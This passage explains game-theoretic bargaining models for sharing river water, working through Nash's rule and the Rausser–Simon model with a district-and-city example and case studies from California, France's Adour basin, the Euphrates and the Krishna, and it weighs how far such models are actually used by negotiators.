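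Applying Nash's rule separately each year avoids this. The district gets 75 units and the city 55 in wet years, and 45 and 25 in dry years. The averages are still 60 and 40 if wet and dry years are equally common, and neither side ever gets less than its fallback.

But drought would probably lower the city's fallback, because the district takes its water first. If the city could secure only 5 units in a dry year, Nash's rule would give the district 52.5 and the city 17.5. The downstream city would lose bargaining power just when it most needed water, so it has good reason to settle the fallbacks for dry years before anyone knows which years will be dry.

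VoxEU's *Games can help* describes one of the few models that simulate users negotiating over water when the supply is uncertain. It covers winter and summer water in the Piave basin in Italy.

### Bargaining over a whole policy

Water users within a country often negotiate over several issues at once. In California's "three-way negotiations" of the early 1990s, farmers, cities and environmentalists discussed how freely people could transfer water rights, how strict environmental standards should be, and how much infrastructure to build. Adams, Rausser and Simon analysed these talks in 1996 with a model that Gordon Rausser and Leo Simon had developed.

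*Structure and bargaining power in multilateral negotiations* (Simon, Thoyer and colleagues, 2003) sets out the model. As in one of the committee procedures described earlier, a lottery picks a proposer in each round, and a proposal passes only if everyone accepts it. But the number of rounds is limited, and if the last round ends without agreement, a default policy takes effect. A party's chance of being picked represents its political influence.

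In the last round of the 100-unit example, the district would propose 80 units for itself and 20 for the city, and the city would propose 40 for the district and 60 for itself. If each is equally likely to propose, the district expects 60 units on average and the city expects 40. In the round before, neither accepts less than this, so both propose 60 for the district and 40 for the city. If the district instead has a two-thirds chance of proposing, it gets 66.7 units and the city gets 33.3, so the chances of proposing act as bargaining weights here too.

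The model doesn't always lead to Nash's solution. Suppose a law caps the district's use at 70 units. In the last round it then proposes 70 and 30, so the average becomes 55 and 45. Nash's rule still gives 60 and 40 because it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Carraro and colleagues report that Adams, Rausser and Simon also found that limits on the agenda affect the outcome of bargaining. A mild limit on infrastructure helped the group that wanted less of it and hurt the others. As the limit tightened, it eventually hurt that group too, because it left less to trade. Dropping an issue altogether lost much of the gain from bargaining. Groups with a better default did better in the final agreement.

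French law has required local negotiations over water since 1992. Thoyer and colleagues applied the Rausser–Simon model to the upper Adour basin in the south-west, where irrigation used 170 million cubic metres a year and the river was short by almost 32 million. The seven parties in the model were farmers from three parts of the basin, two environmental groups, the water manager and the taxpayer. They bargained over three irrigation quotas, the price of water and the sizes of three dams. Thoyer and colleagues used farm and river models to estimate the farmers' benefits.

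In simulations of the Adour talks, Simon and colleagues found that a group of farmers could gain by giving farmers in a better position some of its chances to propose. A joint spokesperson helped the farmers as a whole but could hurt some of them. Even a party with no chance of proposing influenced the outcome, because the others needed its consent.

### Precision and politics

The main objection to these models is that they turn political judgements into exact numbers. A government that receives 63 percent of its claim may take that figure for a scientific finding, although it depends on the fallbacks and weights someone chose. The literature on the Euphrates shows how easily this happens. Saleem and colleagues report that 96.30 percent of Turkey's water demand is met, 84.23 percent of Syria's and 40.88 percent of Iraq's. These percentages come from a 2019 bargaining model rather than from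 measurements, and the model gives Turkey the greatest power because of its economic, political and military strength.

Modelling a water negotiation requires judgement even when data are available. Rausser, Sayre and Simon studied a transfer of water from California's Imperial Valley to San Diego. To find the disagreement point, they assigned probabilities to what might have happened if the talks had failed, and they calibrated their model to the agreement actually reached. They could then examine how other property rights or environmental rules would have changed the deal. But bargaining power can't be inferred from the deal alone, because the estimate also depends on the fallbacks. Suppose the district and the city agree on 64 units for the district and 36 for the city. If their fallbacks were 40 and 20, the district got 24 of the 40 units gained, which implies a bargaining weight of 0.6.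 If their fallbacks were 50 and 10, the district got 14 of the 40, which implies a weight of 0.35.

Defenders of the models can reply that any division of a river involves such judgements, and that a model at least lets others see and challenge them. The city can see that moving the fallbacks from 40 and 20 to 50 and 10 gives it 10 fewer units, and can demand evidence for the change. Formulas without bargaining involve similar choices. Panday, Agarwal and Silori (2025), in *From Regional Disputes to Global Solutions*, divide India's Krishna river among four states according to land area, runoff, population, farmland and water quality. Karnataka gets 41 percent and Andhra Pradesh 14 percent, and a state that objects has to argue for different criteria or data.

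This reply is convincing only if researchers report results for a range of inputs and negotiators use them. There is little sign that negotiators do. Thoyer and colleagues state that their model did not guide the Adour negotiations. The two California models analyse talks that had already taken place, and the Mekong study offers its results as advice to lenders such as the World Bank. In 2005 Carraro and colleagues found that software designed to support negotiations had rarely been used in real ones.

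A more modest use is to rule out proposals that would fail under any reasonable inputs. In the table for the district and the city, the district never gets less than 50 units, so a plan that offers it 45 will probably fail whichever row is closest to the truth. In *Modeling Negotiations Over Water and Ecosystem Management*, Goodhue, Sayre and Simon (2016) study political viability under uncertainty in California's Delta, where cities, farms and an ecosystem depend on the same water.
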